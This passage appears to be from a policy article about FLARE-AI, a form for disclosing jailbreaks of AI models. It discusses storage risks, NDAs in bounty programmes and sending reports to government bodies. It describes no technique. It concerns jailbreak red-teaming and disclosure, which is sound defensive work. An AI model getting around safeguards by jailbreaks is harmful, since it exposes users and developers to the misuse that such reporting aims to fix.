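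Sharing reports widely also creates risks. A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would attract thieves, so FLARE-AI does not keep copies by default and lets the researcher choose who receives a report. Small developers may find it harder than large ones to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues improved the form with advice from 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

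Non-disclosure agreements might prevent bounty testers from using it at all. Laws on reporting incidents may not help either, because a jailbreak found in a private programme has usually not harmed anyone.

A developer could change one clause of its non-disclosure agreement to let testers send a copy of each report to a named government body. Anthropic has already promised to pass on significant jailbreaks itself. If officials also received reports directly from testers, they could check whether the company had left any out.
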